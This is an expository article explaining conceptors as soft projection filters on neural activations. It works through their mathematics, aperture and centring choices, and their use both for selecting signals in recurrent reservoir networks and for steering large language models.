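# Conceptors: describing and steering neural networks by the subspaces their activations occupy

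## Background on activations, subspaces and steering

A conceptor is a matrix computed from a collection of a neural network's internal states. Multiplying a new state by this matrix preserves the directions in which the collected states were large and weakens the rest, so the matrix acts as a filter for whatever the network was processing when those states were collected. *Controlling Recurrent Neural Networks by Conceptors* (Jaeger, 2014) introduced the idea as a way to make one recurrent network (a network whose state at each time step feeds into the next) reproduce any of several stored signals on demand. Since 2024, researchers have computed the same kind of matrix from the internal states of large language models to change which task a model carries out or what attitude its text expresses.

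### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one. Each list then passes through a stack of layers. The list that a layer holds for one token is an *activation*, written h below. It can be pictured as a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has numbers. Gemma-2-2B-IT, one of the smaller models in conceptor research, has 26 layers and activations of 2,304 numbers, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers. In a recurrent network, the activation is the list of neuron values at one time step, and Jaeger's introductory examples use 100 neurons.

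Current language models are mostly transformers. A transformer layer has two parts: attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network, which works on each token separately. Each part computes an update and adds it to the activation that was already there. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the rule for layer ℓ as

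h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + (attention update) + (feed-forward update).

After the last layer, the model rescales the vector, multiplies it by a matrix with one row for every token in its vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. The running sum is called the *residual stream*. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced the practice of treating it as a channel that all parts of the model share.

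The additive rule matters for steering because later layers take the sum as their input. An experimenter who alters h at one layer therefore alters the input of every later layer, without changing the model's weights. The rule also partly justifies speaking of a direction "in the model" after measuring it at a single layer, as *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) does. But the content of the stream changes with depth, which limits this justification. Early layers tend to hold more grammar and local word sense, and later ones more abstract material.

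A model produces activations for every token in a sentence, so each study has to choose which to use. *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors* (Postmus and Abreu, 2024) uses those of the final token of each prompt. *The Geometry Of Conceptors In Neural-Activation Spaces* (Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues, 2026) averages over all tokens of a sentence at a layer halfway through the model, and uses the last token as a control. The results of the two methods therefore describe somewhat different sets of activations.

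### Directions, subspaces and projections

A *direction* is a vector u of length 1, and the dot product uᵀh measures how far an activation h extends along it. Many properties that people have names for seem to correspond to directions. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, lists sentiment, gender, truthfulness and refusal among the properties for which researchers have found directions. He distinguishes a weak form of this "linear representation hypothesis", that some features are approximately directions, from a strong form, that nearly all are. He considers the strong form almost certainly false for transformers.

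A *subspace* consists of several directions and all their combinations. For example, two different directions span a plane. Language models appear to use subspaces of more than one dimension. *Talking Heads*, a 2024 paper on how layers pass information to one another, reports that models store features in small subspaces of the residual stream, from which later layers retrieve them. It gives a three-dimensional example in GPT-2.

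An *orthogonal projection* keeps the part of h that lies in a chosen subspace and removes the rest. For a single unit vector u, the projection matrix is uuᵀ. For k mutually perpendicular unit vectors, it is P = UUᵀ, where the columns of U are those vectors. The projection leaves any vector in the subspace unchanged and maps any vector perpendicular to the subspace to zero.

To choose a subspace from data, one collects many activations and asks in which directions the cloud of points stretches. Two dimensions are enough to see how this works. Take four points at (2, 2), (−2, −2), (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5). They form a narrow cloud along the rising diagonal. Multiply each point x by its own transpose and average the results to get the *second-moment matrix*

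R = average of xxᵀ = [2.125, 1.875; 1.875, 2.125],

where the semicolon separates the rows. Most vectors change direction when R multiplies them. The exceptions are the *eigenvectors*, which R only stretches or shrinks, and the factor for each is its *eigenvalue*. Here the eigenvectors are the two diagonals. The rising one has eigenvalue 4 and the falling one 0.25. Each eigenvalue equals the average squared distance that the points reach along that axis, so the cloud extends about 2 units one way and 0.5 the other. An ellipse with those axes is a fair summary of it, and in more dimensions the ellipse becomes an ellipsoid.

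The conceptor, C = R(R + λI)⁻¹, keeps all the axes of R and scales the states along each one by a factor between 0 and 1 that grows with its eigenvalue, so it is often called a *soft projection*. An ordinary projection would keep the long axes and remove the short ones, which requires choosing how many to keep. When Jaeger fed a sine wave into his 100-neuron network, the states spanned all 100 dimensions, although nearly all of their energy lay along a few. Projecting onto all 100 would have meant using the identity matrix, which filters nothing, and he considered any smaller number of axes essentially arbitrary.

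### Where a cloud lies and how it spreads

The average of the four points above is the origin. If each point moves by (3, −3), the cloud keeps its shape but R changes considerably. The falling diagonal, formerly the short axis, now has an eigenvalue of 18.25, while the rising diagonal still has 4. This is because R measures squared distance from the origin, and most of that distance now comes from the cloud's position.

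The *covariance* matrix avoids this by subtracting the average μ from every point first. For the shifted cloud it still has eigenvalues 4 and 0.25. The general relation is

R = covariance + μμᵀ,

so the uncentred second moment combines the spread of the cloud with its position, and the covariance has only the spread.

The conceptor literature uses the terms "correlation matrix" and "covariance matrix" loosely. Jaeger calls the uncentred average of xxᵀ a "correlation matrix", and Postmus and Abreu use both terms for this same quantity. In ordinary statistics, a correlation matrix is a covariance matrix after each variable has been rescaled to unit variance. The 2026 geometry paper is clearer because it first subtracts a reference point c and states which one it uses. Setting c to the average gives the covariance, and setting c = 0 gives the uncentred second moment.

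The choice between the two matrices matters because they can lead to different filters. If the average activation is large, an uncentred conceptor gives its direction a factor close to 1 and passes it almost unchanged. A conceptor fitted to the covariance gives that direction a large factor only if the examples also vary along it. Two studies could therefore each report a conceptor for positive sentiment even though the main axes of their filters point in different directions.

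### Probes and mean differences

Suppose we have activations for sentences with two labels, one for sentences like "This film is wonderful" and the other for sentences like "This film is awful". Researchers call each side of such a contrast a *pole*. There are two standard ways to look for the label in the activations.

A *linear probe* is a classifier that assigns each activation h a score wᵀh + b. Training chooses the weights w and the offset b so that positive examples tend to score higher than negative ones. The usual measure of success is ROC-AUC, the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. With three positive and three negative examples there are nine such pairs, so a probe that orders eight of them correctly has an AUC of 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, Triantafyllopoulos,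 Cho and colleagues (2026) trained probes for depression on two datasets and obtained AUCs of 0.96 to 0.99 across layers on one, but only 0.60 to 0.64 on the other.

A high AUC shows that an outside observer can recover the label from the activations with a linear rule. Testing whether later layers use that information requires an intervention. Braun describes a 2023 example in which Neel Nanda and colleagues trained probes on a network that predicts moves in the board game Othello and found that its activations encode the state of the board linearly. When they added the probes' directions to the activations or subtracted them, the predicted moves changed, which is evidence that the network uses this information.

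The other standard tool is the *mean difference*, δ = μ₊ − μ₋: the average activation at one pole minus the average at the other. It needs no training. It is also the usual starting point for *additive steering*, which changes the model's behaviour by adding a fixed vector at a chosen layer:

h′ = h + βv.

Here v is the steering vector, often δ itself, and β sets the strength. In 2023, Alexander Turner and colleagues built an early steering vector by subtracting the activation for "Hate" from the activation for "Love", and used it to make a model's text more positive. Their method, Activation Addition, used a single pair, while Contrastive Activation Addition, which Nina Panickssery and colleagues published in 2024, averages the differences over hundreds of pairs.

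Braun tests the later method on several behaviours, including a preference for immediate reward. A typical question in that dataset offers a choice between 10 dollars now and 100 dollars after a week. He runs each question through Llama 2-7B-Chat twice, once with the impatient answer filled in and once with the patient one, and records the activation at the answer token at layer 13. He subtracts the patient activation from the impatient one, averages this difference over 250 questions, and adds the average at layer 13 whenever the model generates text. The only extra computation at run time is one vector addition. The effect varies a good deal between behaviours and between prompts, which is one reason to look at richer methods.

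A steering vector can be computed without a contrast. Postmus and Abreu's baseline averages the activations for prompts that demonstrate a task, such as lists of antonym pairs, and adds that average to the activation for a new prompt.

### What a single vector leaves out

The mean of a cloud of activations gives its centre, but not its width or the direction in which it is elongated. The difference between two means, δ, also lacks this information, so two tight clusters can have the same δ as two long, overlapping streaks.

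The vector δ can be zero even when two groups differ. Suppose group A has points at (2, 0) and (−2, 0), and group B has points at (0, 2) and (0, −2). Both groups have their mean at the origin, so δ is zero and additive steering has no effect. A linear probe cannot separate the groups either, because every choice of w gives an AUC of exactly 0.5 on these four points. But A lies along one axis and B along the other, so a conceptor fitted to A with a suitable λ would keep most of each point in A and map B's points to zero.

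Adding βv moves every activation h by the same amount in the same direction. Filtering with C, which gives Ch, instead rescales the components h already has along the axes of C, so an activation with no component along one of those axes gains none.

It is not yet known whether real concepts resemble the toy case, and there are decent reasons to doubt it. Single directions have worked surprisingly well for some behaviours, most famously the refusal of harmful requests. In the geometry paper, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that reconstructing activations may take more directions than influencing behaviour does. They also caution that a conceptor's extra axes may come from the topic or wording of the example sentences. Some of the evidence against single directions also counts against conceptors. Braun cites experiments in which small networks encode different items by how far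 an activation extends along an axis. A conceptor is a linear map, so it scales an axis by the same factor at every distance from the origin.

The main question from here on is whether the shape of the cloud carries information about a concept that the network uses. The formula returns a matrix for any set of activations, even those for randomly chosen sentences, so obtaining a conceptor doesn't answer it. Small samples add to the concern. *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* fits each concept to 200 sentences, and 200 points can occupy at most 200 of Gemma-2-2B-IT's 2,304 dimensions. Some axes will be long just because these sentences happened to differ in length or subject. Better evidence would be that the fitted shape captures something about new examples that the means do not, or that filtering by it changes the model's output in ways that adding a vector does not.

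Jaeger's 2014 report applied conceptors to recurrent networks and signals such as sine waves. In 2018 Tianlin Liu, João Sedoc and Lyle Ungar applied them to language, refining embeddings, the vectors that represent words and sentences. A 2019 paper used them to remove social bias from word embeddings. In 2024 Postmus and Abreu used conceptors to steer two language models, GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion). Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues followed with two papers in 2026. The first fits a single conceptor to both poles of a concept and steers with it, and the second works out mathematically what such a conceptor contains. Sedoc and Ungar co-wrote the 2018, 2019 and 2026 papers, so much of the evidence on language comes from one group of collaborators.

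## The conceptor matrix, its aperture and its quota

The formula C = R(R + λI)⁻¹ solves a small optimisation problem. Suppose we want a matrix M that reproduces every activation x in a set as closely as possible, so that Mx is near x, and we also want the entries of M to stay small. Jaeger expresses this as minimising

average of ‖x − Mx‖² + λ‖M‖²,

where ‖M‖² is the sum of the squared entries of M and λ is a positive number. If only the reconstruction error counted, the best choice would be the identity matrix, which returns every activation unchanged. If only the size of the matrix counted, it would be the zero matrix. The value of λ sets the price of size against error, and Jaeger calls the result a "regularized identity map".

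### From the objective to the gains

Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues write out the standard derivation. It uses the trace of a matrix, tr, which is the sum of its diagonal entries. Since ‖v‖² is the trace of vvᵀ, and the average of xxᵀ is R, the objective equals

tr((I − M)R(I − M)ᵀ) + λ tr(MMᵀ) = tr(R) − 2 tr(MR) + tr(M(R + λI)Mᵀ).

The derivative of the objective with respect to M is 2M(R + λI) − 2R, and setting this to zero gives M(R + λI) = R. The eigenvalues of R are averages of squares, so none is negative. Adding λ makes them all positive, so R + λI has an inverse. Multiplying both sides on the right by that inverse gives M = R(R + λI)⁻¹. The objective is a bowl-shaped quadratic in M, so this is its only minimum.

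To see what C does, take an eigenvector u of R with eigenvalue r. Adding λI turns the eigenvalue into r + λ, so the inverse divides u by r + λ, while R multiplies it by r. Hence

Cu = g u, with g = r/(r + λ).

This factor g is the *gain* of the axis u. The conceptor keeps the axes of R and replaces each eigenvalue with a gain that is at least 0 and below 1. Treating each axis separately gives the same result. A gain of g leaves a fraction 1 − g of the signal unreconstructed, and the total loss for the axis is r(1 − g)² + λg², which is lowest at g = r/(r + λ).

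Postmus and Abreu write the objective with the sum of the squared errors, but their formula for C requires the average. Minimising the printed version numerically would give a different filter, because with their 100 prompts the effective λ would be 100 times smaller.

### Aperture and quota

Papers usually quote the *aperture* α instead of λ, with λ = α⁻². A larger aperture means a smaller penalty, so the filter lets more through. The four points from the earlier example had an R with eigenvalue 4 along the rising diagonal and 0.25 along the falling one. At α = 1 the gains are 4/5 = 0.80 and 0.25/1.25 = 0.20, and the conceptor is

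C = [0.5, 0.3; 0.3, 0.5].

The conceptor maps the activation (3, 1) to (1.8, 1.4). The part of the activation along the rising diagonal, (2, 2), shrinks to (1.6, 1.6), and the part along the falling diagonal, (1, −1), shrinks to (0.2, −0.2).

The average gain over all d dimensions, tr(C)/d, is the *quota*. Jaeger reads it as the fraction of the state space that a conceptor takes up. Here is how the gains and the quota change with the aperture:

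| α | λ | Gain where r = 4 | Gain where r = 0.25 | Quota |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.04 | 0.002 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

Gains of 1 and 0 give the same quota, 0.50, as two gains of 0.5, so the quota measures how much a filter passes overall but not how selective it is.

The gain is one half when r = λ. Since √r is the typical distance that activations reach along an axis, an axis keeps more than half of its signal when this distance exceeds 1/α. An axis with r ten times λ has a gain of 0.91, and one with r a tenth of λ has a gain of 0.09. If the eigenvalues fall off steeply, few of them lie between λ/10 and 10λ. This is why most gains in Jaeger's 100-neuron examples were close to 0 or 1.

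As the aperture shrinks, all gains go to zero but stay in proportion. When λ is much larger than every eigenvalue, C is approximately R/λ, so the two gains in the example stay in a ratio of nearly 16 to 1. A small aperture therefore gives a weak but highly selective filter. Postmus and Abreu multiply the filter's output by a constant, which can restore its size.

As the aperture grows, the gain of every axis with a non-zero eigenvalue approaches 1, and C approaches the orthogonal projection onto the span of the fitted activations. This projection is the identity only if the activations span the whole space. Jaeger's sine wave excites all 100 dimensions, so its conceptor approaches the identity. A signal that repeats every five steps drives the network through five states, so its conceptor approaches a projection onto five dimensions.

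Changing the aperture of an existing conceptor doesn't require the original activations. The ratio g/(1 − g) equals α²r, so doubling α multiplies it by four. For a gain of 0.20, the ratio rises from 0.25 to 1, which gives the new gain of 0.50 in the table. Gains of exactly 0 or 1 don't change. Fitting a conceptor to data at a finite aperture never produces a gain of 1, but logical operations on conceptors can, so Jaeger's general definition allows it.

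An eigenvalue r = 1 of R gives a gain of 1/(1 + λ), which is 0.50 at α = 1. In a list of special cases, Postmus and Abreu wrongly state that this gain is always 1. Jaeger has a list of the same form, but his concerns the adjustment of existing gains, where the rule is correct.

### Choosing the aperture

The effect of the aperture α depends on the scale of the activations. Doubling every activation multiplies R by four, which has the same effect on the gains as doubling α. Jaeger took the name "aperture" from photography, where the light that reaches the film grows with the square of the lens opening. He used α = 10 to retrieve sine waves and values between 630 and 1,000 for chaotic signals, in networks whose states lie between −1 and 1. Postmus and Abreu tried values from 0.001 to 0.1 in language models. Converted to lengths (1/α), Jaeger's 1,000 becomes 0.001 and Postmus and Abreu's 0.05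 becomes 20. We can't tell which filter was more permissive by comparing the apertures without the scale of the activations.

The most direct way to choose α is to try several values and keep the one that performs best on the task. Postmus and Abreu searched four apertures together with the layer and strength of the intervention. They recommend 0.1 in their conclusion, but their appendix lists 0.05 as the optimum on every GPT-J task and on most GPT-NeoX tasks. This discrepancy is sizeable because halving α quadruples λ. A grid of four values also locates the optimum only roughly.

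Jaeger wanted a rule for choosing the aperture without human judgement. One of his proposals is to pick the aperture at which ‖C‖² grows fastest as log α increases. This growth rate is the sum of 4g²(1 − g) over all axes, where g is the gain on each axis. An axis contributes most when its gain is 2/3, so the rule tends to select apertures that give many axes intermediate gains. For the four-point example, it selects α ≈ 2.4, which gives gains of 0.96 and 0.59.

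Jaeger compared the gradient rule with a criterion that requires running the network and picks the aperture at which the conceptor removes the smallest share of the signal's energy. Both chose apertures close to those that reproduced the stored signals best, though the gradient rule's were slightly too small for the patterns that repeat every five steps. He describes both criteria as "purely heuristic" and says that he tried dozens of others, some of which worked equally well. The gradient rule depends only on the eigenvalues, so it will also return an aperture for activations from randomly chosen sentences.

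Fixing the outcome instead of the parameter is another option. *A conceptor by any other name*, a post on the forum LessWrong, mentions choosing α to reach a target quota. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues tie the penalty to the data in several experiments by setting

λ = τ tr(R)/d.

Because tr(R)/d is the average eigenvalue of R, rescaling the activations multiplies λ and R by the same factor and does not change the gains. The main setting is τ = 1, and the reconstruction tests also try 0.1 and 10.

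Even this choice is not fully neutral when there are few examples. With 200 activations in 2,304 dimensions, at least 2,104 eigenvalues are zero, and they pull the average down. An axis of average strength among the other 200 then has an eigenvalue about 11.5 times λ and a gain of 0.92. If α is fixed instead, quotas at different layers partly reflect how large the activations are there, which makes quota harder to use as a guide to layers.

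### How many axes the examples allow

The output of each matrix xxᵀ always lies along x. R is an average of N such matrices, so it has at most N non-zero eigenvalues, and C has at most N non-zero gains. Subtracting the examples' average first lowers this limit to N − 1, because the centred activations sum to zero. The LessWrong post uses 275 vectors for different personas that a language model can adopt, which span at most 274 dimensions after centring.

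A direction absent from the examples has r = 0, so its gain is 0 at every aperture α. A conceptor fitted to 200 sentences in Gemma-2-2B-IT therefore has a quota of at most 200/2,304, or 0.087. With the 100 prompts that Postmus and Abreu use, C approaches a projection onto at most 100 dimensions as α grows, not the identity, as they write. An activation from a new text will usually have some component outside that space. The plain filter Ch deletes this component entirely, whereas it only scales down components along the directions that the sample contains.

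### Older names for the same filter

A top-k principal-component projection uses the same axes as a conceptor fitted to the same matrix, but gives the k strongest axes a gain of 1 and the rest a gain of 0. The conceptor avoids the arbitrary choice of k, though the person fitting it still has to choose α.

Soft gains have two mathematical advantages. A conceptor changes smoothly with the data, whereas a hard projection can jump if the eigenvalues on either side of its cutoff are nearly equal, because a small change in the data can then swap which axis is kept. The average of two conceptors is also a matrix with gains between 0 and 1, while the average of two different projections is not a projection.

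Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues compared a hard filter (a projection) with a soft one (a conceptor) on the same 20 axes. They estimated the mean difference between two poles from two separate small samples, filtered one estimate, and measured its distance from the other as a loss, which was 1 without a filter. When each sample had one sentence per pole, the conceptor had a lower loss than the projection in all 60 conditions. For sentiment in Gemma-2-2B-IT, the losses were 0.600 and 0.950, respectively. With the largest sentiment samples, the unfiltered estimate had a lower loss than the conceptor-filtered one in all 20 conditions. Shrinking an estimate reduces its error when noise dominates, but increases it when the estimate is already good. Multiplying the projection by a constant below 1 would also have shrunk the noise, so the comparison doesn't show that the conceptor's graded gains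 caused the improvement.

*Ridge regression* predicts a quantity from data by least squares, with a penalty on the size of the coefficients. A conceptor is a ridge regression of the activations on themselves, and each row of C holds the coefficients for predicting one coordinate from all of them. In ordinary ridge regression, if R has an inverse, multiplying the unpenalised coefficients by C gives the ridge coefficients exactly, which is why C is also called the *ridge shrinkage operator*. The sum of the gains is what statisticians call the effective degrees of freedom of the regression, and the quota is that number divided by d.

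In signal processing, the same matrix is a *Wiener filter*. Suppose a signal with second-moment matrix R arrives with added noise that has variance λ in every direction and is unrelated to the signal. Multiplying the noisy observation by R(R + λI)⁻¹ gives the linear estimate of the signal with the least mean squared error. An axis with four times as much signal power as noise power gets a gain of 0.80.

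The comparison is helpful because it lets us interpret λ as a noise level, but in conceptor research the experimenter chooses λ without measuring the noise. R also already includes any irrelevant variation in the activations. If the topic of the example sentences varies more than their sentiment, the filter will treat topic as signal. The Wiener result guarantees the best reconstruction under its assumptions, but that reconstruction may not isolate a concept.

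*Tikhonov filter factors* come from problems such as removing blur from a photograph, where directly inverting the blur would magnify tiny errors. For a matrix with singular values σ (the factors by which it stretches its principal directions), the method multiplies each component of the solution found by direct inversion by σ²/(σ² + λ). The arithmetic is the same as for a conceptor, with σ² in place of the eigenvalue r, although a conceptor doesn't solve an inverse problem. A common alternative, dropping the small singular values altogether, corresponds to the top-k projection.

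*A conceptor by any other name* says that the construction is not new and traces it back to Wiener and Kolmogorov's work on filtering in the 1940s. That seems right about the formula. Jaeger's contribution was to fit one such matrix to each signal, place it inside the feedback loop of a network to select that signal, and develop ways to adjust, mix and logically combine the matrices.

### The ellipsoid picture

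Papers often draw a conceptor as an ellipsoid, making it easy to see which directions the filter favours. The ellipsoid is the set of vectors produced by applying C to every vector of length at most 1, and the lengths of its half-axes are the gains. In the example at α = 1, it is an ellipse with half-axes of 0.80 and 0.20.

C is a linear map, so it applies the same gains to activations near the original cloud as to those a thousand times further away. The ellipsoid picture therefore misleads readers who take the ellipsoid for a region that holds activations. For example, C sends (20, 20) to (16, 16), far outside the ellipse. Jaeger's overview nevertheless describes network states as "clipped to fall within the ellipsoid", and Postmus and Abreu write of ellipsoidal regions and of projection onto a target ellipsoid.

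C shrinks activations towards the origin, not towards the cloud, and it does so each time it is applied. A component with a gain of 0.80 falls to 0.64 of its original size after two passes, whereas an orthogonal projection has no further effect after the first. In Jaeger's recurrent networks, an S-shaped function keeps each neuron's output between −1 and 1, and the connections between neurons supply new activity at every step. Neither mechanism is present when a conceptor is inserted at one layer of a language model.

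### Centring and the average activation

The origin also affects fitting. An uncentred R contains the term μμᵀ, so its largest eigenvalue is at least ‖μ‖², even if the examples hardly vary in the direction of their mean μ.

When the four example points shift by (3, −3), a centred conceptor at α = 1 still has a gain of 0.20 along the falling diagonal. An uncentred conceptor has a gain of 0.95 along that diagonal, so the weakest axis becomes the strongest.

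Language-model activations are prone to this effect. Postmus and Abreu note that the cloud of activations tends to be offset from the origin in a consistent direction whatever the task. If that offset is large, the strongest axis of an uncentred conceptor for antonyms may mostly reflect the average activation of ordinary text, and the strongest axis of a conceptor for capital cities would be nearly the same. A simple check is to compare the strongest axis with the average activation for unrelated text.

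If fitting subtracts a reference point c, the filter has to use the same point:

h′ = c + C(h − c).

Postmus and Abreu tested a version of this in which c was the average activation over 200 general web texts. They also multiplied the filtered part by a strength constant. On five tasks in GPT-J, accuracy differed from the uncentred conceptor's by less than four percentage points. The difference may be small because both versions preserve the general offset, the uncentred one through a strong axis and the centred one by adding c back.

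Their reference point is the average over general text, so the fit keeps whatever distinguishes the average antonym prompt from ordinary text. Subtracting the antonym prompts' own average would remove that difference and leave only the variation among the prompts. A conceptor fitted that way could miss most of what distinguishes a concept that mainly shifts the whole cloud of activations.

### Cost

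Fitting a conceptor takes one inversion of a d × d matrix, and the work grows with the cube of d. This happens once, before the model generates anything. Jaeger also gives a rule that avoids the inversion by updating C a little for every new activation:

C ← C + η[(x − Cx)xᵀ − λC],

where η is a small step size. The first part in the brackets corrects the reconstruction error on x, and the second makes all entries of C decay.

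The storage a conceptor needs grows with d². Postmus and Abreu calculate 67 megabytes for d = 4,096 in 32-bit numbers and 268 megabytes for d = 8,192. A steering vector with 4,096 entries takes about 16 kilobytes. A conceptor computed from few examples can be stored in less space. With 100 prompts, at most 100 axes have non-zero gains, and storing only those axes and their gains takes about 1.6 megabytes at d = 4,096. Diagonal conceptors, a variant used with recurrent networks, store only one gain per neuron.

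At run time, the filter adds a matrix-vector multiplication for every token. Postmus and Abreu propose to eliminate it by merging C into the weights that follow, since W(Ch) = (WC)h. They would replace each of the attention layer's query, key and value matrices W, which determine how information moves between tokens, with WC. Switching the filter on or off then requires swapping weights, which is awkward when a model processes several texts at once and only some need steering.

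The merge is exact only where the filtered activation goes straight into W. In a transformer, the residual stream also carries h past the attention part, and most models normalise h before it reaches the query, key and value matrices. Merging C into those matrices filters what one attention layer receives but not the residual stream, so it doesn't reproduce the intervention Postmus and Abreu tested. An exact version of that intervention has to apply C separately, which at d = 4,096 takes about 17 million multiplications per token, or about 0.8 million with only 100 stored axes.

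## Selecting and recognising patterns in recurrent networks

A recurrent network can learn to produce a repeating signal without input, and the same connections can store several such signals. Jaeger's conceptors determine which one the network produces.

His networks are *reservoirs*, which are recurrent networks with random internal connections. In ordinary use, training changes only the output weights. Jaeger describes the network with two equations:

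x(n+1) = tanh(W\* x(n) + w p(n+1) + b)

y(n) = vᵀx(n)

Here x(n) is the activation at time step n, p is the input signal and y is the output. W\* holds the random connections, w the input weights, b a constant for each neuron and v the output weights. The S-shaped function tanh keeps every neuron's activation between −1 and 1. Jaeger scales W\* so that the influence of the starting state fades and, after a short initial period, the activation depends only on the input signal.

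His standard example uses 100 neurons and four signals. Two are sine waves with periods of about 8.83 and 9.83 steps. The other two are a repeating sequence of five random values and a slight variation of it. The example therefore tests whether a filter can separate near-duplicates as well as signals of different kinds.

### Loading the network and retrieving a signal

The procedure has five steps:

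1. Drive the network with each signal in turn, discard the run-in, and record 1,000 activations per signal.
2. Compute R for each signal and fit one conceptor to it, which gives C₁ to C₄.
3. Find new connections W such that W x(n) ≈ W\* x(n) + w p(n+1) for every recorded activation of every signal.
4. Fit a single set of output weights v that recovers the input from the activation for all four signals.
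5. Switch off the input, start from a random state, and run x(n+1) = Cⱼ tanh(W x(n) + b), where j is the signal to retrieve.

Jaeger calls the third step *loading*. The right-hand side is what each neuron received while the signal was driving the network, and the left-hand side is what it receives from the other neurons alone. If the two matched exactly, a network in a state that belongs to the first sine wave would move to that wave's next state without input. The fit is a ridge regression. One variant leaves the random connections unchanged and fits an additional matrix that imitates the effect of the input.

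With the matching conceptor, the network reproduced each of the four signals. The mean squared errors were 0.000033 and 0.000014 for the sine waves, and 0.0040 and 0.0019 for the five-step signals. An error of 0.0040 corresponds to a typical deviation of about 0.06, on signals that Jaeger plots between −1 and 1. He shifted the outputs in time before comparing them with the originals, because a network started from a random state can enter the cycle at any point.

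A network loaded with only one signal reproduces that signal without a conceptor. Jaeger reports "an entirely unpredictable dynamics" when a network is loaded with several signals and runs without a conceptor.

Jaeger also loaded four chaotic signals, the Lorenz, Rössler, Mackey-Glass and Hénon attractors, into a network of 500 neurons. Training a recurrent network to generate even one of these had been considered difficult, and he knew of no earlier attempt to train one network on several. Each conceptor retrieved its own attractor at a suitable aperture. The evidence is weaker than for the periodic signals because Jaeger judged the match by eye, from plots of the output against its own earlier values. Measuring the error step by step would be of little use, since two correct runs of a chaotic system soon drift apart.

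If the aperture in these runs was too small, the loop was too constrained and the different attractors began to look alike. If it was too large, the activity became over-excited. Apertures within about a factor of ten gave visibly good results, and setting the small gains to zero widened this range to about a factor of a thousand.

### Why the filter holds a signal in place

Suppose the network is in a state that belongs to signal j, plus a small error. Jaeger fitted the conceptor Cⱼ to return the states of signal j almost unchanged, but the error usually has components along axes with small gains. Where the gain is 0.1, Cⱼ removes nine tenths of the error at each step, so the error can grow only if the connections amplify it more than tenfold before Cⱼ is applied again. Cⱼ also suppresses the states of the other three signals to the extent that they lie outside the axes it passes.

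The conceptor can't correct errors along the strong axes because it lets them through. It also doesn't contain the order of the states, because R is an average over time and stays the same if the 1,000 recorded activations are shuffled. The loaded connections W supply the order, and the conceptor restricts where the activations can go. Both are necessary for the network to produce a sine wave with a period of 8.83 instead of some other movement through the same region.

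The clouds for different signals can also overlap considerably. Jaeger measured the similarity of two clouds with a generalised squared cosine, which is 0 for orthogonal subspaces and 1 for clouds of the same shape. The similarity between a sine wave and a five-step signal was about 0.6 when computed from the matrices R, higher than he thought reasonable from looking at the neurons. Similarities computed from the conceptors separated the two kinds of signal much more clearly. One likely reason is that R gives most weight to its longest axis, which the clouds may share, whereas a conceptor gives all the strong axes similar gains.

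These results are good evidence that a subspace can control behaviour, because exchanging one 100 × 100 matrix for another changes the signal while the connections stay the same. But two features of the setting help the method. The filter acts inside a feedback loop, so its effect accumulates over many steps, and Jaeger trained W by regression on the same activations he used to fit the conceptors. A pretrained transformer has neither feature. Its training ends before anyone fits a conceptor, and an activation passes through a filter at a given layer only once per token. The model does receive the token it generated as its next input, but not the filtered vector.

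The retrieval experiment also does not show whether retrieval depends on the shape of the activation cloud. Adding a constant vector at every step can change a recurrent network's behaviour too, so the natural comparison would be to give each signal its own vector and test whether the network still separates the two sine waves.

### Mixing two conceptors

A weighted mixture of two conceptors can make the network produce signals that it never received. Jaeger used

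C = (1 − μ)C₁ + μC₂

for the two sine waves, where μ = 0 gives the first and μ = 1 the second. He then varied μ from −2 to 3. The output remained close to a sine wave throughout, and its period went from about 7.5 to 11.9 steps. The two training periods differ by only one step, so the range of periods grew by a factor of 4.4. Jaeger points out that speed is hard to change in this way, because no processing of the output can speed up the oscillation that generates it.

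When μ is outside the range from 0 to 1, the mixture may not be a conceptor. For example, if C₁ and C₂ share an axis on which their gains are 0.6 and 0.9, the mixture has a gain of 1.5 on that axis at μ = 3, so it amplifies the signal there instead of damping it. The experiment worked anyway, but the theory of conceptors doesn't explain why.

Extrapolating beyond the two five-step signals was less orderly. The differences between them grew in both directions, and at the far ends the output stopped repeating every five steps and instead moved around a closed curve. The details depended on the network's initial random connections. When Jaeger moved the mixture from a five-step signal to a sine wave, the output changed gradually. He also mixed all four conceptors at once, extrapolating within each pair of similar signals and between the two kinds, but he shows those outputs only in 15-step plots.

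Interpolation also has limits when the periods are further apart. In *Adaptive control of recurrent neural networks using conceptors*, Pourcel, Goldmann and colleagues (2024) trained a network of 256 neurons on two sine waves, one with a period of 20 steps and the other with a period of 25, 30 or 35. The amplitude of the intermediate waves fell as the difference between the periods grew. With periods of 20 and 35, the oscillation stopped completely for mixing values between 0.35 and 0.85.

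One explanation they give is that averaging conceptors shrinks the gains. If C₁ fully passes only one axis and C₂ fully passes only a perpendicular one, their equal mixture has a gain of 0.5 on both. Every step then halves the activity, and the connections have to compensate. They also note that the output weights, which in this design feed the network's prediction back as input, were trained only on the two original waves.

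The figures come from different networks, so they aren't directly comparable. But extrapolating from two close periods worked better than interpolating between two distant ones, so the distance between the fitted subspaces seems to matter more than whether the new signal lies between the old ones.

### Conceptors that form during recall

A conceptor for N neurons has N² entries, as many as the network has connections. Jaeger thought it implausible that a brain would store one for every memory, so he let the network form its conceptor during recall and called the result an *autoconceptor*.

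The network first receives a short stretch of the signal as a cue. During the cue, the online rule from the previous section builds a rough conceptor, starting from the zero matrix. The input then stops, and the network runs with this conceptor applied at each step while the same rule keeps adjusting it to the activations the network now generates.

The adjustment changes which gains are possible, because the conceptor now shapes the activations to which the rule fits it. Take an axis along which the activations have average energy q before filtering. A gain of g reduces this to g²q, so a stable conceptor has to satisfy

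g = g²q / (g²q + λ).

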